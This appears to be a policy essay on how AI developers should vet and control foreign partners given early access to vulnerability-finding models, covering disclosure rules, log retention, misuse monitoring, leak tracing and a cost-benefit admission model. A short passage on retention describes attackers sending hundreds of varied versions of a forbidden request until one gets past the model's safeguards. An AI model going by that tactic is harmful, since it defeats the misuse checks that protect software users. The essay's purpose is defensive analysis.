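Claude Security, the scanning product, is a stricter arrangement because the customer can't prompt Mythos. The customer selects a repository, Mythos scans it, and the customer receives each flaw's category, severity and suggested fix. But even a company's own repository usually contains open-source libraries that many others use. The developer could compare the repository with public code and set tighter rules for the parts that match, such as banning exploits and requiring a report to the maintainer within a week. A determined user could disguise copied code, so somebody would still have to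 check a sample of the scans.

Caps on usage can limit how much a partner could leak. Neither company's published terms seem to include a cap designed for this. A spending limit would be a poor substitute because attacks are cheap. Each Windows exploit cost about $2,000 with Mythos Preview, so a budget of $20,000 a month would pay for ten a month.

A cap on unfixed flaws would work better. If a partner finds 100 serious flaws a month and can fix 20, it will have 480 unfixed ones after six months. If the developer pauses the scans whenever 40 are unfixed, a thief can steal at most 40. The drawback is that the partner no longer sees all 100 flaws, so it can't pick out the worst 20 to fix first.

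Partners also have to keep the model away from their customers, so OpenAI requires them to use it in an internal workspace or project. Anthropic can remove a partner that uses the model to serve customers without approval. Anthropic says that in October, a partner that wanted to run a managed service for customers had to confirm six security commitments and name a company officer to sign off on them. The developer can then hold that officer responsible if the service leaks.

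### Whom partners may tell

The first Glasswing partners had to keep their findings within the programme. Anthropic relaxed this rule in May, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Partners can now share their findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, maintainers, the press and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms. Anthropic's spokesperson said partners had asked for confidentiality protections at the outset, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

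The wider rule lets a bank warn other banks about a flaw in software they all use, but it also lets a partner tell a government agency that may want the flaw for its own attacks. A developer could require a partner it is less sure of to report a flaw first to the software's maker, then to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maker doesn't answer, and to everyone else after the fix. The partner could warn others sooner if attackers were already using the flaw.

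No contract can release a partner from a mandatory disclosure law like China's. Before the first scan, a developer should therefore ask what the partner must report, and prohibit using the model on code where a report would endanger people elsewhere. The partner could also promise to tell the developer about each report it files, where the law allows, so that the makers of any affected software can fix it sooner.

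The terms should also cover how a partner stores its findings. The partner could keep them all in one encrypted system that records who opens them, keep them out of email, and delete each exploit once the fix is installed.

### Retention and its critics

A developer can't enforce most of these rules without records of what partners do with the model. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and each looks like an ordinary failure by itself.

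OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have zero data retention, which means OpenAI stores none of their prompts or answers. Daybreak partners don't get this automatically. A GPT-6 Cyber project with zero data retention generally has to use a separate monitoring system called Private Safety Processing.

Many companies objected to data retention. Banks, hospitals and law firms must follow rules about who may see their clients' information, and some would have to notify every client and rewrite contracts before another company could store it. A partner can avoid part of the problem by using invented patient records when it tests hospital software, but a penetration test on a live system may expose real ones.

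Logs of vulnerability research are also a security risk. A month of logs from 200 partners could describe thousands of unpatched flaws, so someone who broke into the developer's systems could learn more than by breaking into any single partner's. Anthropic limits this risk by deleting most logs after 30 days. By default its staff can't read them, and when its automated systems flag something, only a small group of approved reviewers can look. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

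Foreign partners have another reason to object, because US courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. A French utility may worry about this for the same reason a developer worries about a partner's government. OpenAI offers storage in several regions, including Europe, Japan and India, but guarantees processing within the region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. An Indian bank's prompts could therefore be stored in India but processed elsewhere.

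The developers and cloud providers have offered three compromises. In the first, a partner using Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud can let Amazon review its content instead of sharing it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

The second is OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which they can use to decide whether to act. The customer can share the content if it wants to appeal.

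Anthropic followed about two weeks later with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, after what *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes as pushback from enterprises. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the logs for misuse, but the warnings go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system wasn't generally available by 2 December. Until it is, partners in the verification program must accept data retention unless Anthropic has exempted them.

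Anthropic's design suits a bank that the developer already trusts and that fears an outsider stealing its logins. It is much less suitable for a partner the developer has doubts about, because the person who receives the warning may be the one misusing the model. At Trenchant, the warning might have gone to Peter Williams. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI's staff also get a signal. A developer could reasonably let established partners hold their own logs but insist on seeing at least the warnings from new ones.

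Thirty days of logs is also short for investigating a leak. If a partner finds a flaw in March and attackers use it in June, the ordinary log will already have been deleted. The partner could keep its own encrypted record of each finding until users have installed the fix, and send the developer only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the record's contents. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but if the partner later produces the record, the developer can recalculate the code and check whether the record has been changed.

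### Hidden markers in shared documents

A developer sometimes has to send the same report to many partners, for instance to warn them about a flaw in software they all use. If each copy is slightly different, the developer can trace a leak to the partner that received that copy. One sentence might say "large" or "big", or two harmless lines of a proof of concept might come in either order. Each such variation doubles the number of possible copies, so seven variations allow 128 different copies, enough to give each of 100 partners its own.

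If someone posts the whole report, the developer can use the seven variations to identify the partner that received that copy. A fragment that contains only three of the variations is less useful, because it fits 16 of the 128 possible copies, or about 12 of the 100 partners.

Two partners who compare their copies can defeat this scheme. In the table, A and B are the two versions of each variation.

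| Copy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 37 | A | B | A | A | B | A | B |
| Partner 49 | A | B | B | A | A | A | B |
| Mixture they publish | A | B | B | A | B | A | B |

The two copies differ in the third and fifth places. The partners take the third from one copy and the fifth from the other, and the result exactly matches the copy the developer sent to partner 53, who was not involved.

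More variations make this harder. If 100 were assigned at random, the two copies would differ in about 50 places. Any mixture of the two would match at least one of the guilty partners in about 75 places or more, while an innocent partner would match in about 50 and rarely in more than 65. But 100 variations are hard to hide in a two-page report, and a single partner can remove most of them by asking a language model to rewrite the text. Markers in the proof of concept are a little harder to remove, because careless changes may break it.

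Microsoft has reportedly used such markers, but it was unclear whether its February 2021 Exchange notice to MAPP members contained any, according to TechCentral. A developer has to add markers before it suspects anyone.

### Matching an attack to the logs

Markers don't help with flaws that a partner itself finds. When attackers use a new exploit, the developer can instead search its logs for sessions in which the model found the same flaw. It can see who ran the session, when, and whether the user asked for an exploit.

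A match on the flaw alone is weak evidence that a partner leaked it, because different people often find the same flaw. Suppose, using invented rates, that partners find 10,000 flaws and leak one in 1,000 to attackers, who independently discover one in 100 before the fix. The developer would see 110 matches, 10 from leaks and 100 from coincidence. A partner with a match would have only about a 9% chance of being the source.

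Details of the exploit can change the chance of a leak a great deal. For example, the attackers' code and the code in the partner's session might share an odd, unnecessary step. If half of leaked exploits shared such a feature with the logged code, but only one in 200 independent ones did, the developer would expect ten leaks for every coincidence, and the chance of a leak would rise to about 91%. But two people who ask the same model for an exploit may well get similar code, so an attacker with a stolen account elsewhere could make an innocent partner look guilty.

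Timing can rule out a partner as the source more reliably than it can show that the partner was the source. If the attacks began before the partner found the flaw, the partner can't have been the original source. Finding no match in the logs doesn't rule a partner out, because the log may have expired or the partner may have used another company's model.

### Responses to a breach

The developer should tell the software's maker about the flaw before questioning the partner. A guilty partner that learns of an investigation has a reason to use or sell the flaw while it still works.

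| Response | When it fits | What it can still achieve once a flaw is known |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Any match or broken rule that needs explaining | Shows which other flaws may have leaked, so that makers can fix those first |
| Reduced tier | A careless breach, or a match the partner can't explain | Stops the model writing exploits for the partner, which can go on scanning and patching |
| Suspension | Signs of an intruder or a continuing leak | Stops the account from finding more flaws |
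| Expulsion | Strong evidence of a deliberate leak, or repeated breaches | Prevents future leaks through the account and may deter other partners |

None of these responses makes anyone forget the flaw, so asking the partner questions is often the most useful response in the first few days. OpenAI prepares for this by requiring applicants to be willing to provide more information after they get access. Quick answers and login records make it easier to prioritize the next fixes, though they don't prove that the partner is innocent.

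Moving a partner to a lower tier requires less proof of wrongdoing than expelling it, because the move does less harm if the partner is innocent. In 2021, Microsoft considered moving some companies out of MAPP's top tier or sharing less with those close to certain governments. Two people familiar with the review said Microsoft was unlikely to remove the program's Chinese members. A partner in a lower tier can still write an exploit for a flaw it already knows about, either by hand or with another model.

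Suspending access works best against an outsider who has stolen a login. It can backfire if the partner was using the model to write patches, because the partner's known flaws then stay unpatched for longer. The developer could block scanning but still allow patching, or move the partner to a managed service. It should also set a date for a decision, perhaps two weeks away, because otherwise a suspension based on weak evidence can become permanent without anyone having to justify it.

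An expelled partner keeps its findings and has little reason to cooperate. The developer can demand that the partner delete them but can't check that it has. Before closing the account, the developer should therefore use the partner's disclosures and the developer's logs to list the unpatched flaws the partner knows about, as completely as possible, and report each flaw to the software maker that can fix it.

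## How can the tests be combined into a decision?

After checking an applicant's country, owners, staff and security, a developer must decide whether to admit the applicant and on what terms. The procedure below is new and untried, though it borrows from several published proposals.

The main proposal is *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Under its approach, developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage who gets medium-risk ones, and by default deny high-risk ones to all but selected defenders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes hosted access to the most capable systems, granted on the basis of legitimate need, organizational responsibility, safeguards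 and the consequences of misuse. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) favours verified, trust-based access, partly because limiting access to a closed group makes the benefit depend on one vendor's private decisions.

### Four steps

Applied to a single foreign applicant, these ideas suggest four questions:

1. Does a law, a sanction or one of the developer's own rules forbid access?
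2. What would the applicant fix that nobody else would fix in time?
3. What could leak, through whom, and what would attackers gain?
4. What is the narrowest access that still delivers most of the benefit?

Legal bars come first because they are quick to check and no benefit can outweigh them. The developer's own rules can also rule out an applicant. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China or Russia. Since September 2025 it has also barred companies majority-owned by entities in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. A Chinese hospital therefore can't get Mythos from Anthropic today, however well it would do on the other three questions. But a developer can change its own rules, so it should occasionally put some applicants barred by them through the remaining steps to see what benefits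 are lost by excluding them.

The developer assesses the benefit before the risk because the benefit is easier to investigate. If nobody at the applicant can write a patch, the developer doesn't need to trace who owns it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes ranking defenders either by reach, meaning how many customers they protect, or by consequence, meaning how much damage an attack on them would do. It also suggests considering recovery time. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

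The third step is to apply the questions about disclosure laws and the checks on the organization itself, and the fourth is to choose among the conditions of use.

### A simple model

The second and third steps produce two quantities that the developer can compare. It should admit the applicant when

A > p × H

where, over a fixed period such as the six months until the next review:

- A is the harm averted: the expected cost of attacks that will happen if the developer refuses the applicant but not if it admits it.
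- p is the probability that the applicant leaks.
- H is the added harm: the cost of the attacks that a leak would make possible, minus what the same attackers could do anyway with other tools.

The developer can estimate A by multiplying the number of extra serious flaws the applicant would fix by the chance that attackers would have used each one and by the average damage.

The best evidence on A so far is from Mosk, who compared Glasswing's launch partners and IBM with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't get Mythos. Relative to those firms, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

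The exploited share fell by more than half because the company disclosed more than twice as many flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that the programme prevented attacks. It may still have prevented some, since some of the flaws fixed this summer might otherwise have been exploited next year.

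Excluded companies also got some indirect help. Independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other vendors' code after the launch. A refusal does slightly less harm to an applicant if such researchers already examine its code.

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a foreign company makes hospital records software. Attackers would use 1% of the flaws it leaves unfixed, each attack would cost $10 million, and there is a 1% chance that the company leaks. (The first figure is between the two in 442 that VulnCheck found and Mosk's 1.4%, but both of those describe flaws that somebody had already disclosed.)

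| Access | Extra flaws fixed | A | H | p × H | A minus p × H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | 20 | $2.0m | $20m | $0.2m | $1.8m |
| Direct scans of its own code | 30 | $3.0m | $100m | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| Scans and exploit writing | 36 | $3.6m | $400m | $4.0m | −$0.4m |

The developer should widen access only if the extra harm averted exceeds the extra expected leak damage. Moving from the managed service to direct scans averts another $1.0 million of harm and adds $0.8 million of expected leak damage, so it is narrowly worthwhile. Adding exploit writing averts another $0.6 million of harm but adds $3.0 million of expected leak damage, so the developer should allow scans but not exploit writing.

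Nobody can measure p precisely, but often the developer only needs to know whether it is above or below a threshold. Here, direct scans are better than the managed service as long as p is below 1.25%. If doubts about the company lead the developer to estimate p at 2%, the developer should offer the managed service instead of refusing.

### How the added harm shrinks

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the timing of a release as a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The attacker only needs a working exploit, while the defender also has to test and distribute a patch, so giving both a better model at the same time doesn't help the defender and can leave it worse off. Giving the model to the defender first helps, but the lab has to weigh that gain against the downsides of delaying the public release. The game has only one defender, so it is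 more useful for deciding how long to restrict a model than whom to admit. Its capability figures come from a panel of language models, which is fairly weak evidence.

In the admission rule, H depends on the defenders' lead, because a leak adds a lot of harm while attackers have no comparable model and almost none once they do. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the leading open-weight models now perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview reached its first partners by April, so with that lag an open-weight equal was due between August and November. But the paper distinguishes this lag from the time attackers take to switch to a new model, and an average lag may not hold for the most dangerous skills.

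A joint British and American government test in July suggests that it didn't. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, summarize the results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 used none of the 41 flaws in Chrome's script engine to run code of its own choosing, whereas the best closed models averaged 20. The gap was smaller on a simulated attack on a company network, which Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times.

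This partly answers an objection from the R Street Institute, which argues that tiered access doesn't stop attackers from getting models that are good at finding flaws, and only keeps unselected defenders from using them. For finding flaws, that seems roughly right, and H is small. For writing exploits, H was still large in July, though newer open-weight models may have reduced it since. The developer should therefore estimate H separately for each capability and update the estimates every few months. In the hospital example, granting access to exploit writing becomes worthwhile once the added harm falls below a fifth of its present value, if the benefit stays the same.

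The benefit of admission may also change. If the rival model is open-weight, the applicant can run it too and needs the developer less. The case for admission is strongest when a hostile state has built or stolen the rival model and keeps it to itself, because the applicant then faces better-equipped attackers and a leak would add little to what they can already do.

### How many partners are too many?

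If each of n partners independently has a probability p of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200, and the expected number of leaks rises from 0.5 to 2.

How much this matters depends on what leaks. If a foreign intelligence service gets to use the model through one partner, a second stolen login gives it little more. The 51st partner raises the chance of that first leak by 0.6 percentage points, but the 201st raises it by only 0.13, because another partner has probably leaked already. But each partner's list of unpatched flaws is mostly new to the attackers, so a tenth leaked list can do as much harm as the first. A second leak of access to the model can also do as much harm as the first if it goes to someone new, such as a ransomware gang.

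The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because partners share cloud platforms, login systems and contractors. In the extreme case, if the whole 1% risk came from one contractor that serves every partner, the chance of a leak would be 1% whether there were 50 partners or 200, but a leak would expose them all. Shared weaknesses therefore make leaks rarer but larger than the formula predicts. The risk per partner may also grow with the programme, because a bigger group is a more attractive target.

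Partners also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 190 of the 200 have a 0.5% chance of leaking and the other ten have a 10.5% chance, so that the average is still 1%. Removing those ten lowers the chance of any leak from 87% to 61%, while removing ten of the others barely changes it. Good vetting can therefore reduce the risk more than keeping the programme small, provided that the developer can identify the high-risk partners.

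Another approach is to estimate the risk of a leak from the number of people with access. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used three exposed scandals, including the US surveillance programme PRISM, to estimate how often people who know a secret reveal it. The rates ranged from about 4 to 245 per million people per year. If 200 partners each had 75 users, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, his formula gives a 6% to 62% chance that at least one of the 15,000 would leak within a year. Grimes deliberately estimated low, and his cases involved whistleblowers more than people selling secrets. Such a wide range is a good reason not to take the 1% figure too seriously.

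### Four invented applicants

| Applicant | Decision | Would get more if | Would get less if |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned grid operator in an allied country | Direct scans of its own software | It has a skilled team with permission to test live systems | Its engineers can't change the software |
| Private bank in country group D:1 | A product that scans only its payment code | It fixes flaws quickly and quietly for six months | A Chinese company buys a majority of it |
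| Security vendor with a Chinese research subsidiary | On hold, then a head-office team only | It closes the subsidiary and stops selling in China | The subsidiary supplies China's intelligence service |
| National response team in a non-aligned state | Incident analysis and finished advice | It maintains software that ministries depend on | It belongs to an agency that carries out attacks |

The grid operator's state ownership doesn't matter at the first step, because its country is an ally outside Group D. The operator wrote the software that balances supply and demand, and nobody abroad will examine it. A leak would mainly endanger the operator. It should therefore get direct access to the model to scan that code.

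However, the operator buys its substation controllers from a manufacturer and can't patch them, so the manufacturer should apply for access to test them. If the operator couldn't change its balancing software either, it would need a managed service and probably some engineers.

**The bank.** The US licence exception favours banks even in D:1 countries. This example assumes that the developer offers its services in the bank's country and that the law there requires only software makers to report flaws. The bank's programmers can fix its payment system within days.

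The main worry is that officials might pressure the bank into lending them its account. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer puts the chance of this as high as 10% and expects the bank's repairs to avert $1.5 million of harm. If the account can examine any code, lending it to officials might add $100 million of harm. The expected harm is then $10 million, so the developer should refuse access. If the product scans only the payment system, the added harm might be $5 million and the expected harm $0.5 million, so the developer can grant access even if it doesn't trust the bank's government.

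The **security vendor** has its headquarters in Singapore and does some of its research at a laboratory in Shanghai. Hospitals in 30 countries use its firewall, and the potential benefit of giving it access is the largest of the four. But its subsidiary also sells the firewall in China, so the company may have to report every flaw in it to China's industry ministry within two days.

In that case the leak is close to certain, so the decision depends on whether finding a flaw is better than leaving it alone. Suppose the model finds 25 flaws, and attackers would have found and used 1% of them if nobody had looked. If the ministry gets the reports weeks before the patches, state hackers might use 2%. At $10 million per attack, the search averts $2.5 million of harm and causes $5 million. Faster patches would reduce the harm it causes by shortening the time in which attackers can use a report.

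The developer should put the application on hold until the vendor shows that nobody in Shanghai can reach the findings. It could then let a team in Singapore use the model to scan products the group doesn't sell in China, but not to write exploits. If the laboratory turned out to be one of the "technical support units" that supply the Ministry of State Security's database, separate logins would no longer be enough, and the developer should refuse the whole group direct access.

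**A national response team** handles incidents and warns others, but it usually maintains little software. Programmes have treated such bodies inconsistently. ENISA got access to Mythos 5, while the French agency ANSSI couldn't join Xen's embargo list. Microsoft has a separate scheme, MAPP for Responders, which gives response teams data on malicious web addresses and legitimate Microsoft files, but not the early guidance on vulnerabilities that MAPP itself provides.

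A similar arrangement would suit this applicant. The applicant could use the model to analyse malware and confirm reported flaws, and the developer could send it finished warnings about software its country uses. It would need wider access if it also maintained, say, the national identity system. If it belonged to an intelligence agency that carries out attacks, it should get only the warnings, and only once a patch exists.

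A country's non-alignment by itself matters little at any step. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported in June that a few Indian organizations had received Mythos Preview, although India has no defence treaty with the United States. The article didn't name them, so we can't tell which facts persuaded Anthropic.

### Who should decide?

The developer knows its model best, holds the logs and can act within days, but it knows little about spies. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that developers design early-access programmes without full visibility into the threats, and argue for the US government to lead complementary ones. Officials may know from classified sources that a vendor's laboratory works for an intelligence service, which no company register would reveal.

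But a government weighs the harms and benefits differently. If a foreign water utility gets access, most of the benefit goes to people in that country, while a leak could hurt people anywhere. Officials who count only harm at home will set A close to zero and refuse nearly everyone abroad. Agencies that carry out cyberattacks may also prefer certain foreign networks to stay unpatched. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a government can use access controls as political leverage, and that countries worried about losing American models may turn to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS led Europe to build its own system, Galileo.

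An independent body would have neither customers nor hackers of its own. But it would need secrets from both the developer and the government, which would create another place they could leak from. Setting it up would take time, and the countries involved would have to agree on who sits on it. Early access gives a head start of only a few months, so a body that starts work in 2028 would not help today's applicants.

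The developer should probably decide, with limited roles for the other two. The government would publish its legal bars and have ten working days to warn the developer about an applicant. If it wanted to block an applicant without a legal basis, it would have to say so in writing. Woodward and Rogoyski ask for something similar between states, including published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies.

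A small independent panel could review a sample of decisions every quarter. It would read the files with country names removed but relevant facts kept, such as "must report flaws to a ministry within two days". If the panel would have admitted many of the applicants that the developer refused, the developer has probably been judging applicants by country name rather than by the evidence. Refused applicants could appeal to the same panel.

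### Fairness and openness

A rule against Russia punishes an engineer in Moscow for laws she didn't write. The procedure reduces this problem by basing decisions on what an organization's government can demand of it, and by considering nationality only where the law requires it. It can't remove the problem, because an honest company under a bad disclosure law still gets less access than an equally honest company elsewhere. That is defensible when direct access would endanger people in other countries, who didn't write those laws either, but much harder to defend when a managed service would have been safe and the developer didn't offer one.

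Blanket exclusion also hurts people outside the excluded country. Mosk's comparison group includes Lenovo and Huawei. If the American partners remove twice as many flaws as these companies do, the owner of a Lenovo laptop in Ohio is also less safe.

Commercial interest is a different kind of bias, and it mostly favours large customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, and all three sell Anthropic's models. They also maintain some of the world's most widely used software, which was a good reason to choose them, so outsiders can't tell how much commercial interest mattered. A developer could keep its sales staff out of admissions and publish how many applicants it accepted and refused, by country and by whether they were already customers. Outsiders could then see whether non-customers with similar evidence were refused more often.

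The AI developer can publish the evidence it requires from applicants. This tells impostors what to fake, but how much that helps them depends on the criterion. A front company can copy a policy document in an afternoon, but it can't quickly produce two years of public security fixes that other developers have used. The person behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent more than two years earning trust, which is longer than the head start that early access gives. A patient intelligence service may already have an identity with that kind of history, so the AI developer should keep some details of its vetting secret, such as which records it compares and what makes it suspicious.
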